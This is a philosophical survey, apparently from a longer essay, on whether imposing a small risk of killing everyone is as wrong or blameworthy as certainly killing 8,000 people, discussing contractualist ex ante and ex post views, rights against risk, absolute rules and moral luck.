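Sophia Reibetanz's main example for the ex post view is a field that a hundred labourers are about to till, where one of them is certain to hit an unexploded mine and be seriously injured. Only you can find and remove the mine, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so you will get pneumonia if you go out. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of the injury, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this is plainly wrong, because everybody knows that one labourer will be maimed, and not knowing which one is no reason to treat his complaint as weaker.

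Scanlon originally favored the ex post view for a related reason. Suppose a rule selects a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether or not they agree. If the experiments advance medicine enough, the rule improves everyone's prospects, so nobody could object to it in advance. Suikkanen reports that Scanlon had adopted the ex ante view by 2013.

An ex post theorist needs a way to give advice before the outcome is known. Steuwer's method ranks the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off. Different people may occupy the same place in different outcomes. Each place gets a complaint, discounted by the chance that whoever occupies it comes to no harm. In Scattered risk, the person in first place is practically certain to die. The person in 7,800th place has about a 99 per cent chance of dying, the 8,000th about 50 per cent, and the 8,200th about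 1 per cent. Beyond the 9,000th place there is practically no risk.

Reibetanz set a narrower limit, under which a future victim's complaint counts in full only if there is certain to be a victim. Steuwer, following Otsuka, thinks this is indefensible, because a lottery otherwise sure to kill somebody would no longer meet that condition if the coin might land on its edge. The limit has an odd result when risk is scattered, since the minuscule chance that nobody dies would be enough for thousands of foreseen deaths to be treated as 8 billion trivial complaints.

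### The four cases on each view

Full aggregation is the view that harms and benefits always add up. It gives the same total in every case, while each of the other views is based on the strongest complaint that one person could make.

| Case | Full aggregation: expected total | Ex ante view: strongest complaint | Ex post view: strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victims | 8,000 deaths | certain death | certain death |
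| Drawn victims | 8,000 deaths | one-in-a-million chance of death | certain death |
| Scattered risk | 8,000 deaths | one-in-a-million chance of death | practically certain death |
| Single gamble | 8,000 deaths | one-in-a-million chance of death | one-in-a-million chance of death |

In Single gamble, everybody shares the same fate, so it makes no difference whether we list people by name or by how badly they fare. Either way, each place on the list has a one-in-a-million risk of death. The two views that don't add complaints together disagree about Drawn victims and Scattered risk, but on both, the strongest complaint against the one act that could kill everybody is about a one-in-a-million risk.

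### Killing by lottery

The ex ante view is hardest to defend in Drawn victims, where each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, so this risk is about the same as that of ten car trips. If the agent stands to lose something that she would reasonably run that risk to keep, she has the strongest complaint, and a simple ex ante view lets her kill 8,000 people to keep it.

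Frick's reply to the medical experiments might also work here. He holds that when a principle governs an activity with several stages, the agent must be able to justify each stage to everyone at the time. The experimenters can justify drawing the names, but they can't justify then operating on particular people who refuse. An agent who draws 8,000 names and then shoots those people fails the same test. But in Drawn victims the draw takes place after the agent has acted, and she does nothing further, so there is no later stage to justify. The test would apply only if she could still stop the killing once the names were known.

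Steuwer revises the ex ante view to count people's objective chances, even when nobody can identify the people at risk. The Californian whose genetic predisposition makes the dust cloud fatal therefore has a full complaint. A president could apologise to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" and be addressing a particular person, even if nobody knew who it was. But if the process is truly random, an apology to whoever turns out to die is not yet addressed to anyone. On this view, drawing the 8,000 names before acting would give each of those people a full complaint, while drawing them afterwards would give nobody more than a trivial one. Steuwer accepts this for the roulette wheel and its one victim, but it is much harder to accept when 8,000 people die for a modest gain.

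Frick's other answer is that complaints are only one part of morality. Suppose Gareth, a miner, is trapped and will almost certainly die unless his employers spend all their safety money on rescuing him. They could instead spend it on reducing the other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. With a hundred other miners, this would save two lives on average, and Frick thinks the employers should rescue Gareth. With a million, it would save 20,000, and he thinks they should let Gareth die, because people's well-being then outweighs what they owe him. Philosophers call Gareth an identified victim and the 20,000 statistical victims. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a similar conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He concludes that the ex ante view identifies something important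 but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

Francis objects that these reasons of well-being would have to weigh deaths against deaths without ever letting headaches outweigh a death. Reasons that could do both would amount to a complete theory of aggregation, making the ex ante complaints redundant. Frick can answer that the complaints still explain why Gareth takes priority over two statistical miners, if he does. But this answer brings the ex ante view closer to the equivalence claim, because if Drawn victims is wrong due to the number of expected deaths, that number is the same in Single gamble.

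*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view, which judges a risk by each person's chance of harm, cannot explain why the victims of a permitted risk should receive compensation. On that view, each person can complain only about a tiny chance, so the dead have no more to complain about than the survivors. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* recommends judging ex post instead, by who ends up dead.

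### Forbidding vaccines and driving

The ex post view, by contrast, seems to forbid too much. In Frick's vaccine case, the strongest complaint against the risky vaccine comes from a child who dies, and the strongest against the safe one comes from a child with a paralysed leg. The ex post view therefore appears to require the safe vaccine, which leaves each of a million children with a paralysed leg. Discounting complaints by probability does not avoid this result, since the deaths are practically certain. Discounting does weaken the complaint against a single car trip, which will almost certainly kill nobody, but contractualists assess general principles, and some people are sure to die under a principle that lets everyone drive.

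Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argues that the ex post view is still defensible. One defence, which Suikkanen traces to Holm and James, is that banning a useful activity also causes deaths. A country without cars has no ambulances, so whether cars are allowed or banned, some people could object that they would die as a result. This defence may justify allowing driving and flying, but not the risky vaccine, because the safe one kills nobody.

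Suikkanen proposes a hybrid view, which keeps the ex post view's full complaint for every actual harm and adds a complaint about the risk each person faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun does not fire, and can also complain about being shot if it does. In the vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg can complain about the leg and about having faced a 100 per cent risk of it, while a child who dies can complain about death and about having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If complaints about serious risks are strong enough, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger total complaint, and the government may choose the risky vaccine.

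This seems to count the leg twice, once as a harm and once as the certainty of that harm. Suikkanen also points out that adjusting how much risks count can produce a version of the theory that fits whatever verdict seems right. He presents this as an advantage, but a theory that can fit any verdict gives little independent reason to believe any particular one.

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, applies different models to different cases, and would judge a case ex ante when people whose interests might conflict after the event have a duty to waive their claims for the sake of the others. This fits vaccination well, because every child shares in the benefit of the risky vaccine, and a child who insisted on the safe one would leave all the others on crutches. In Scattered risk, the agent keeps the gain and the people she endangers get nothing, so it is hard to see why any of them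 should waive their claims. An ex post theorist can therefore allow the vaccine and still condemn Scattered risk.

### Leniency toward the gamble that could kill everyone

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, shows how far this leniency goes. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 lives on average. On the ex ante view, Arthur should save the patients, because the research improves each inhabitant's chance of living by only one in two million. He should also save them on the ex post view, because the research will save either 100 million people or nobody, so each of the 100 million complaints is discounted by 99.99995 per cent. If the inhabitants faced independent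 risks instead, he could expect about 50 more of them to die without the research, and an ex post theorist could tell him to fund it.

Curran thinks this difference is less strange than it first seems. In her view, an average matters morally only to the extent that it reflects what we can reasonably expect to happen. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that he expects anyone else to die if he saves them, because he doesn't expect that. The agent in Single gamble could say something similar about the 8,000.

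Steuwer formulates a principle that we should treat cases alike if they have the same expected losses and differ only in how those losses are spread over possible outcomes. This is as close as the contractualist literature comes to the equivalence claim, though it concerns permissibility rather than blame. Ex post theorists have a good reason to accept the principle, since a death is no less bad for the person who dies when many others die too. But Steuwer concludes that they cannot accept it and also discount each complaint by its improbability, because such discounting makes the all-or-nothing case look trivial.

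Perhaps, then, both views are wrong. Curran notes that some readers will see her result as a reason to add up complaints, and suggests that there may be no theory that both protects the individual from the crowd and takes catastrophic risks seriously. But in Single gamble, the two views are less lenient than her example might suggest. Arthur can fund the research only by letting ten people die, whereas the gambler has to give up only a modest gain, and even a very weak complaint can outweigh a small enough gain.

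Contractualists can also point out that principles apply to everyone. If a principle allowed anyone to take a one-in-a-million gamble with everybody's life for a modest gain, and five million people did so, the chance that humanity survived would be about 0.7 per cent. Everyone could reject that principle, including the gamblers. The gambler might instead propose a principle that allows the gamble only when hardly anybody else is in a position to take it, and many people with unusual technical powers could truthfully say that they meet this condition. Even if that reply fails, the argument shows that her act is wrong but not how wrong it is, and the argument from repetition has the same limit.

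Critics of the equivalence claim who rely on the table also face a problem. If the seriousness of a wrong depended only on the strongest complaint, killing 8,000 named people would be no more serious than killing one, since the strongest complaint in both cases is against certain death. The equivalence claim depends on the number of killings mattering, and most of its critics would agree that it does. They therefore need a theory that adds up 8,000 killings but not 8 billion tiny risks.

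Ordinary moral judgement doesn't settle the matter. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo put small versions of Drawn victims and Single gamble to people recruited online. In one version, toxic gas threatens 50 people. Concentrating the gas kills exactly five, chosen by lottery, and dispersing it brings a 10 per cent chance that all 50 die. Participants could say that the sure loss was required, that the gamble was required, or that either was permitted. The fewest said the sure loss was required. A considerable number gave each of the other answers, so there was some support for preferring the gamble and some for treating equal expected deaths alike. However, about half of the 400 recruits failed an attention check, and answers about 50 people are weak evidence about human extinction.

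### Do small risks of death add up?

Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, is the most popular attempt to let some complaints add up but not others. Horton (2020) writes in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that many people think sparing enough people paralysis would matter more than saving one life, but sparing any number of people a migraine would not. On the usual version of the theory, a complaint counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing complaint, and the complaints that count are added up. One death is strong enough to count against another, so 8,000 killings are worse than one. It is unclear whether a one-in-a-million risk of death also counts against certain death, or is excluded, as a migraine would be.

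Francis argues that even a very small risk of death counts against a certain death. Suppose a lottery will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers unless we stop it, and we can stop it only by letting one Californian die. Surely we should stop it, even though each New Yorker faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk. Francis adds that the weight of one person's claim cannot depend on how many others have equal claims, or on whether helping her would help them too. If so, it can't matter whether the New Yorkers face a lottery that is sure to kill 800 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that would kill all 8 million. Francis would therefore protect the New Yorkers from that event rather than save 100 Texans from certain death.

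This argument for treating Single gamble like Drawn victims is better than any based on repeating the gamble. It does not depend on a long run, and it starts from a concern for separate persons that contractualists already have.

Curran takes the opposite view of small risks and supports it with a test. A complaint counts against a stronger one only if its holder may refuse to bear the harm when bearing it would spare the other person. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing would expose him to a tiny risk of death, and he would be wrong not to cross. By this test, tiny risks of death don't count against likely death. But the test seems to give the wrong answer in the lottery. Each New Yorker should probably also accept a 1 in 10,000 risk to save the Californian, yet it would still be wrong to let 800 of them die for him. Curran can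 reply that in the lottery we expect 800 actual victims, but that makes the weight of each person's claim depend on what happens to the others, which Francis's second premise rules out.

Steuwer raises a more awkward problem for treating small risks of death as special. Suppose you can save either of two people, but saving one means calling an ambulance, which slightly endangers somebody on the road. If tiny risks of death count even when a whole life is at stake, you are required to save the person who doesn't need the ambulance. Many people think such a small risk should not decide who lives.

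Francis counts small risks of death alongside certain deaths, but doesn't let them exclude minor harms from the count, because otherwise it would be wrong to drive a person with a broken finger to hospital. In each of the four cases, the claims add up to 8,000 deaths and easily outweigh one agent's modest gain, so all four acts are wrong. The verdicts can differ if the gain is a small convenience for billions of people. The victims in Named victims face certain death, so their claims exclude the conveniences from the count. In the other cases nobody has a claim that strong, and enough conveniences could outweigh all 8 billion risks. Francis's theory therefore treats Drawn victims, Scattered risk and Single gamble alike, but treats Named victims differently when many people stand to gain a little.

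Horton objects that it would be bizarre for a theory to put one identified life before any number of migraines and yet let enough migraines outweigh the death of somebody chosen at random. Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and screens on planes make up roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people conclude that the factories must close. If production instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, closing the factories would seem much more reasonable. The example shows that people feel a difference between identified and statistical deaths, though they may also accept the factories because they haven't thought about the pollution.

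Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, also defends limited aggregation, by showing that Horton's challenge arises even without risk. According to Wu, limited aggregation actually conflicts with certain principles about making a series of choices, which there are independent reasons to doubt. Horton has also argued that limited aggregation gives erratic verdicts when groups of claimants merge, for example by turning two losing groups into a winning one. Hart defends it against that charge in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*.

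### Losses that are nobody's complaint

Another approach compares how bad people's prospects are instead of their complaints. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* does this for rescues, starting from each person's chance of survival. A captain must choose between a small island with one person on it, which the ship is certain to reach, and a large island with four people, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. If nobody knows which of the five people is on which island, heading for the small island gives each of them a 3 in 15 chance of rescue, and heading for the large one gives each a 4 in 15 chance, so the large island is better for everyone. Since it shouldn't matter who the survivors are, the large island is also the better choice when everyone's location is known.

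The same reasoning applies to killing. If we shuffle the identities in Named victims, everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of being among the 8,000, just as in Single gamble. If the gamble were slightly more likely to go wrong, it would be worse for everyone than the shuffled case, and if slightly less likely, better for everyone. The ranking therefore reverses at exactly 8,000 expected deaths. This is a strong argument for proportionality, and it requires neither utilitarianism nor a long run of gambles. But Kowalczyk claims only that one prospect is better than another, and he notes that a version about what people ought to do would need a more controversial assumption.

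The argument also assumes that nothing matters except who lives and who dies. If everybody dies, the world also loses human culture and all future generations, as Kent pointed out. Contractualists exclude such losses from personal complaints, but they can still accept them as reasons of another kind, since Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other. These impersonal reasons would make Single gamble considerably worse than it appears in the table, and perhaps worse than Drawn victims. But they don't restore the equivalence claim, because they don't vary with the number of people killed. If the world's population were 4 billion, the same gamble would have 4,000 expected deaths, but human culture would be just as much at risk.

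## Does a risk wrong people if nobody is harmed?

The agent in Single gamble will almost certainly kill nobody. According to contractualists, each of the 8 billion people she endangers has a small complaint against her. But if the gamble turns out well, those people are no worse off than before, and most of them will never hear of it. Anyone who thinks she is as blameworthy as a person who killed 8,000 people has to explain how she wronged any of the people she endangered.

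Philosophers approach this question through cases of pure risk, in which someone imposes a risk that never results in harm. The standard case comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) discusses a version in which A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. B is asleep and never finds out, so he isn't even frightened.

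Almost everyone would agree that A acted wrongly. Smith thinks B could also claim that A violated his rights, since no amount of fun for A could justify the act and A would deserve punishment for it. But B was not injured, and philosophers disagree about what A did to him.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that A did harm B. On her view, people prefer not to face a risk of death, and A made B's life go slightly worse by frustrating that preference, even though B never knew. Zhou defends a similar account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but acknowledges that most writers deny that people exposed to a risk have suffered harm.

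Rowe objects in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that a risk may be only a degree of belief. If the risk to B is just A's estimate of how likely the gun is to fire, it exists only in A's mind and can't set back B's interests. Finkelstein's defenders can answer that a man whose friends betray him behind his back is also worse off, even if he never feels the effects.

If this account is right, the agent in Single gamble harms 8 billion people whatever happens. The size of the harm would depend on how much people mind the risk, and we have no reason to expect that to match the probability of death. Most people take ten car trips without thinking about the one-in-a-million risk, yet some of them would be furious to learn that a stranger had exposed them to the same risk for profit. The total harm could therefore be much smaller or much larger than that of 8,000 deaths.

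Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that a risk can harm people by reducing their autonomy, which requires a range of options to choose from. A risk is like a trap on a path that somebody might have taken. Even if she was always going to take another path and never learns about the trap, she has one fewer safe option. Oberdiek concedes in a note that some risks don't affect a person's options, such as a trap in a remote forest when she works in a city.

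Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of the article, explains that Oberdiek wants to account for risk in its purest form, so he can't appeal to any distress that B might feel. That leaves only the lost options, which B lost for a second or two while he was asleep and got back in full once the hammer clicked on an empty chamber. Oberdiek could say that a brief loss is still a loss, but it seems far too slight to explain why playing roulette on a sleeping man is so serious.

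The trap is also a poor model for Single gamble. A trap closes one path and leaves the others open, while the gamble adds the same one-in-a-million risk to everything anyone might do. If a safe option must carry no risk at all, nobody had a safe option to begin with. If it only has to be safe by ordinary standards, an extra one-in-a-million risk removes hardly any safe options. A person can fairly resent that the agent gave them no way to opt out, but they could resent that just as much if they were the only one put at risk.

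### A right against risk

Another answer is that B has a right against the risk as well as a right against being shot. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the broadest version, on which people have a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm. The difficulty is that even making toast exposes a neighbour to some risk, since it could start a fatal fire. McCarthy replies that people may infringe a right when they have a good enough reason, as when a dying man takes a drug from somebody's stockpile without asking. Smith finds this unconvincing for toast, because a right can't be worth much if the pleasure of toast is enough to justify infringing it.

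Limiting the right to risks above some threshold doesn't work either. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and A picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. B's risk is one in 600,000, so A infringes no right, yet Smith thinks A's act is still nothing like making toast. With about 167,000 revolvers, B's risk would be one in a million, the same as each person's risk in Single gamble.

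McCarthy attributes the difference between roulette and making toast to A's intentions, since imposing a risk is the point of roulette but only a side effect of making toast. Smith replies with a case in which A's toaster is broken and someone offers to make him toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on B. A now wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better. This matters for Single gamble, where the agent also wants only her own gain.

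Smith's solution is a second measure of risk, which he calls normic risk. It depends on how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would require, rather than how probable it is. The less abnormal the harm, the higher the normic risk. If B dies in the 100,000-revolver game, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the revolvers. If B dies because A made toast, there must be some further explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak, or a reason nobody raised the alarm. Smith proposes that people have a right against high normic risk. On his view, roulette infringes that right however many revolvers there are, but making toast doesn't.

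On this proposal, the description of Single gamble leaves out a relevant detail, which is how the deaths would come about. Suppose the agent's machine picks a number between one and a million and kills everyone if the number is 7. Everyone's death is one of the normal outcomes, so she infringes the rights of 8 billion people. Now suppose that everyone dies only if three independent safeguards fail, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing. The probability is still one in a million and the expected deaths are still 8,000, but a catastrophe would need a good deal of explanation, and she may have infringed nobody's rights. If Smith is right, two acts with the same expected deaths can differ greatly in how they wrong people.

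Smith's account also has an awkward consequence. In McCarthy's example, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with an independent one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The river carries about a 63 per cent chance that somebody comes to harm. But if a fence and trespass laws keep people away from the river, so that any injury would need explaining, Smith's account of the right against risk makes the river the better choice. Smith accepts this, and suggests that anyone who insists that the river is always worse will have to appeal to something besides rights against risk.

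It is also unclear why abnormality should matter so much. Smith tentatively suggests that when harm needs special explanation, the person who acted isn't fully responsible for it, because it is partly due to circumstances outside her knowledge and control. That seems right for someone who makes toast without knowing about the wiring, but it is much less plausible for an agent who knows each safeguard's failure rate and has worked out the odds of all three failing.

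### Do only harms violate rights?

A may not have done anything to B. Some legal philosophers, including Perry (2003) in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, deny that risk is in itself a harm. If they are right, and rights protect people only against harm, then A violated none of B's rights. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) takes a similar view of negligence law when discussing people who sue because someone has raised their risk of a future illness. It argues that the law requires people to take care not to injure others, which is different from a duty not to create risks.

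One argument for this view is that B was never really in danger. Lazar reports that, for Perry, a person who ends up harmed had an objective chance of 1 of being harmed. By the same reasoning, someone who escapes unharmed had a chance of 0, and the risk existed only in people's beliefs. Lazar replies that several theories allow for chances between 0 and 1 even if the world is deterministic. The argument also would not help the agent in Single gamble, where the chance is real by stipulation.

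The view gives implausible results in accidents. In another of Thomson's cases, she turns on her stove and, by a freak chain of events, causes her neighbour's death. If rights protect people against harm and only harm, she has violated the neighbour's right to life by turning on the stove, while A has violated no right by pulling the trigger. Thomson accepted that she ought not to have caused the death, but also that it was permissible to turn on the stove. In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Zimmerman argues that these claims can't both be true. He keeps the second and rejects the first. If the death doesn't show that she did anything she ought not to have done, what a person ought to do can't depend on results alone.

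A defender of the view can still blame A and the agent in Single gamble, as Lazar blames the reckless demolition worker Allie even though her building turns out to be empty. The equivalence claim could therefore still be true, but the view rules out one explanation for it. The person who kills 8,000 people has wronged each of them about as gravely as anyone can. If the gambler has wronged nobody, she would have to be equally blameworthy for some other reason, presumably her attitude to the people she endangered.

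### Lazar's demolition worker

Lazar has an account of that attitude, although he developed it for risks that end in death. In Demolition 1, Allie's building has been quiet, a check found nobody, and she puts the probability that someone is inside at 1 per cent. She blows it up to clear the site and kills Bruce, who was trapped there through no fault of his own. Demolition 2 is the earlier 80 per cent case, in which she hears a voice that could be a television.

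Most people would blame Allie more in Demolition 2, and many would add that she acted wrongly, given what she believed, only in that case. Lazar argues that the killing itself was also worse there, even though Bruce died in both cases. In his view, other things equal, killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more probable it was, from the agent's point of view, that her act would kill an innocent person. By "worse" he means that the killing wrongs the victim more seriously, setting aside whether anything justified it.

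He argues partly from respect. Let *B* be the value of the commercial benefit to Allie and *V* the value she places on not killing an innocent person. She is sure to get the benefit, so by going ahead with a probability *p* of killing someone, she shows that

*B* ≥ *p* × *V*

In Demolition 2, *B* is at least 0.8*V*, so Allie values not killing someone at no more than 1.25 times the profit from clearing a site. In Demolition 1, *B* is at least 0.01*V*, so she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. That may still be too low, but it is much less insulting. Lazar does not require that Allie feel ill will. She might regret Bruce's death, or even believe she is sending him to heaven, and her choice would still show how little weight she gave his life.

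His other argument is about security, which he understands as being able to count on not suffering wrongful harm, rather than merely happening to avoid it. He compares it to friendship. Someone who would drop you if you lost your money isn't really your friend, even if you stay rich. In Demolition 2, Allie shows that she is ready to go ahead whenever the probability of killing someone is 0.8 or less, while in Demolition 1 she shows this only for probabilities of 0.01 or less. Bruce's survival therefore depends more on luck in Demolition 2. If she had exposed another man, Charlie, to the same danger and he had survived by luck, she would have damaged his security just as much as Bruce's.

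If Lazar is right about Charlie, people who come through a gamble unharmed can still complain of disrespect and insecurity. They can't complain of being killed, which Lazar counts as a separate wrong. So if the gamble turns out well, the agent hasn't committed the 8,000 violations of the right to life that the killer has. Whether that also makes her less blameworthy depends on whether luck can affect blame.

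One objection is that the odds don't matter once somebody has tried to kill and succeeded. Lazar notes that Parfit took this view about the number of bullets in a game of Russian roulette. Lazar thinks it is plainly worse to kill someone with a 1,000-chamber gun when 999 bullets are loaded than when one is. If people don't notice the difference, he suggests, that is because a murderous intention makes everything else hard to notice. The agent in Single gamble has no such intention, so if the odds matter at all, they should matter in her case.

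### One life at a time, or 8,000 together

Lazar's inference gives two very different results in Single gamble. Applied to any one person, it implies only that the agent values her gain at no less than a millionth of that person's life. Applied to everyone together, it implies that she values it at no less than 8,000 lives. Suppose that her gain and Allie's are both worth $10,000.

| Act | What the choice shows | Most that the agent can value one life at |
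|---|---|---|
| Demolition 1 | the gain is worth at least 0.01 of a life | $1 million |
| Demolition 2 | the gain is worth at least 0.8 of a life | $12,500 |
| Single gamble, one person at a time | the gain is worth at least a millionth of a life | $10 billion |
| Single gamble, everyone together | the gain is worth at least 8,000 lives | $1.25 |

No one has much to complain about individually, since no government would spend $10 billion to save a single citizen. But the agent treats people as a group with far more contempt than Allie does.

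Disrespect is an attitude towards a particular person, and that is the reason to consider people one at a time. If a stranger may impose a one-in-a-million risk on me for $10,000 without insulting me, it is hard to see how she insults me by endangering other people too. For a similar reason, contractualists don't treat one person's complaint as stronger because other people are also burdened.

On the other hand, the agent made only one decision, knowing that everyone's life was at stake. A man who sells his house for a dollar has shown that he values each brick at no more than a dollar, but that leaves out nearly everything his choice reveals about how little he values the house. The agent's choice likewise implies that she values the survival of everybody alive at no more than $10 billion. It is therefore a weak defence for her to say that she cares a great deal about each person and just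 doesn't multiply that concern by the number of people.

Lazar is inclined to reject the one-person reading, though he says he has no settled view. In a variation on Demolition 2, Bruce is one of ten people who might be the single person inside, so the probability that Allie kills him in particular is only 0.08. Lazar thinks she wrongs him just as much as before, because the wrong depends on the probability that she kills some innocent person, whoever that is.

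Read literally, this standard is harsh on Drawn victims and Scattered risk, where it is certain or practically certain that somebody dies, and very lenient on Single gamble, where the probability is one in a million. But the variation changes only who might die, with exactly one person at stake throughout, so it gives no guidance about an act that would kill 8 billion people if it killed anyone. The inequality can account for such an act, because we can put all 8 billion lives on the other side of it.

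Read that way, the inequality gives a defender of the equivalence claim a link between expected deaths and the agent's attitude, which repetition and individual complaints could not supply. Someone who kills 8,000 named people for $10,000 also values each life at no more than $1.25. If blame depends on how little an agent cares about others, and this figure measures how little, then all four agents are equally to blame.

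However, the figure assumes that the agent trades off chances and lives at a constant rate. Many people who would take a one-in-a-million gamble would refuse to kill 8,000 people for the same money, or for any money, and the gambler's choice doesn't show that she is different. Lazar's argument about security helps explain how the two agents differ. The gambler has shown that she would go ahead with a one-in-a-million chance of killing people, while the agent in Named victims has shown that she would go ahead when she is certain to kill them. So the two could put the same implied price on a life and still differ greatly in what they are prepared to do.

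### Can there be an absolute rule against killing?

Some people would say this difference is decisive, because one must never knowingly kill an innocent person, whatever the benefits, while risks can be weighed against benefits. On that view, the agent in Named victims breaks an absolute rule and the agent in Single gamble may not.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that rules of this kind can't deal with uncertainty. If the rule forbids any act with a probability above zero of killing an innocent person, it forbids almost everything. Applied only when death is certain, it would forbid almost nothing, not even Scattered risk, since there is a tiny probability that nobody dies. The remaining option is to apply the rule when the probability of death reaches some threshold.

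A threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and two acts each have an independent 9 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. Each is permissible if it does enough good, whether or not the agent performs the other. But doing both carries a 17 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, which the rule forbids. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made the same kind of argument in 2006, using a skier who is endangering several people's lives, perhaps without meaning to.

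Splitting an act causes the opposite problem. If the threshold were one in two million, the rule would forbid Single gamble. The agent could instead build a machine with five buttons, each with a one-in-five-million chance of killing everyone, and press them one after another. No single press would break the rule, but the five together would carry practically the same risk as Single gamble.

An absolutist can reply that the rule applies to whole courses of action, so the five presses count as one gamble. This resembles Kirkpatrick's point that several permissible acts may add up to an impermissible one. Huemer thinks this reply fails when the series is long. Suppose the rule forbids any course of action with more than a 10 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below 0.01 per cent. If it were just under that figure each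 time, the chance that at least one of 50,000 convicted people was innocent would be over 99 per cent, so the rule would forbid running the courts at all. Counting each person's acts separately doesn't help much. A juror who had already voted to convict somebody with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent would need stronger evidence in her next trial than a juror who had never voted to convict.

Another reply uses the doctrine of double effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to intend it. The absolute rule would then cover only intentional killing, and people usually know what they intend. Jackson and Smith doubt that anyone can be certain of their intentions, since some may be unconscious. Huemer adds that the agent may still be unsure whether the person she intends to kill is innocent, which brings back the question of how probable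 innocence has to be. The reply also fails to separate killing from gambling. If the deaths in Named victims are a side effect, as they are for the factory owner who opens the valve, a rule against intentional killing doesn't forbid that agent's act either.

A third reply applies the threshold to each potential victim, so that no one may face more than, say, a 10 per cent chance of having their rights violated. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who has several ways to end a just war. One is to shoot a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Another is to let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the cities faces more than a 10 per cent risk, so the rule permits the missile and forbids the shot. It would also fail to forbid Drawn victims, where each person's risk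 is far smaller.

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute rules and give every reason a finite weight. If the reason not to kill somebody has weight *W*, the reason not to act with a probability *p* of killing them has weight *p* × *W*. Killing can still be so serious that only an enormous benefit could justify it. And if the reasons against killing different people add up, the reason against Single gamble weighs 8,000*W*, as much as the reason against killing 8,000 people.

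Finite weights don't have to be proportional to probability. A critic of the equivalence claim might say that risks weigh less than their share of a certain killing, for example that a probability *p* has weight *p*² × *W*. But then an agent could again reduce the total weight against her by splitting a risk into smaller ones. A 1 per cent risk of killing someone would weigh 0.0001*W*, while ten separate risks of 0.1 per cent would weigh only 0.00001*W* in total, a tenth as much for almost the same chance of a death. To prevent this, the critic would have to judge the ten risks together, and then explain which of a person's risks should be judged together.

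## Does blame depend on whether anyone dies?

If good luck makes a person less blameworthy, the agent in Single gamble may be less blameworthy than someone who kills 8,000 people, even if the reasons against the two acts are equally strong.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced in the 1970s and expected to sound like a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces the problem to a conflict between the Control Principle and our habits of blame. According to the principle, we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. If a woman treads on your toes, you stop blaming her when you learn that somebody pushed her. But we also seem to blame people for results they didn't control. In Thomas Nagel's example, two people drive equally recklessly and only one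 of them kills a pedestrian. Most of us blame that driver more, even though neither driver controlled where the pedestrian was.

Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thinks the driver will feel what he calls agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and may, for instance, want to make amends to the family. So causing a death can matter to how a person should feel even when nobody thinks he is to blame. Nagel's reckless drivers are harder to judge, because both are at fault and people disagree about whether the one who kills someone is more to blame.

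### Judging the choice and not the result

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor describe two drivers, Arnold and Brian, who both drive home drunk from a party and go through a red light. Nobody is at Arnold's junction, but Brian kills a pedestrian crossing at his.

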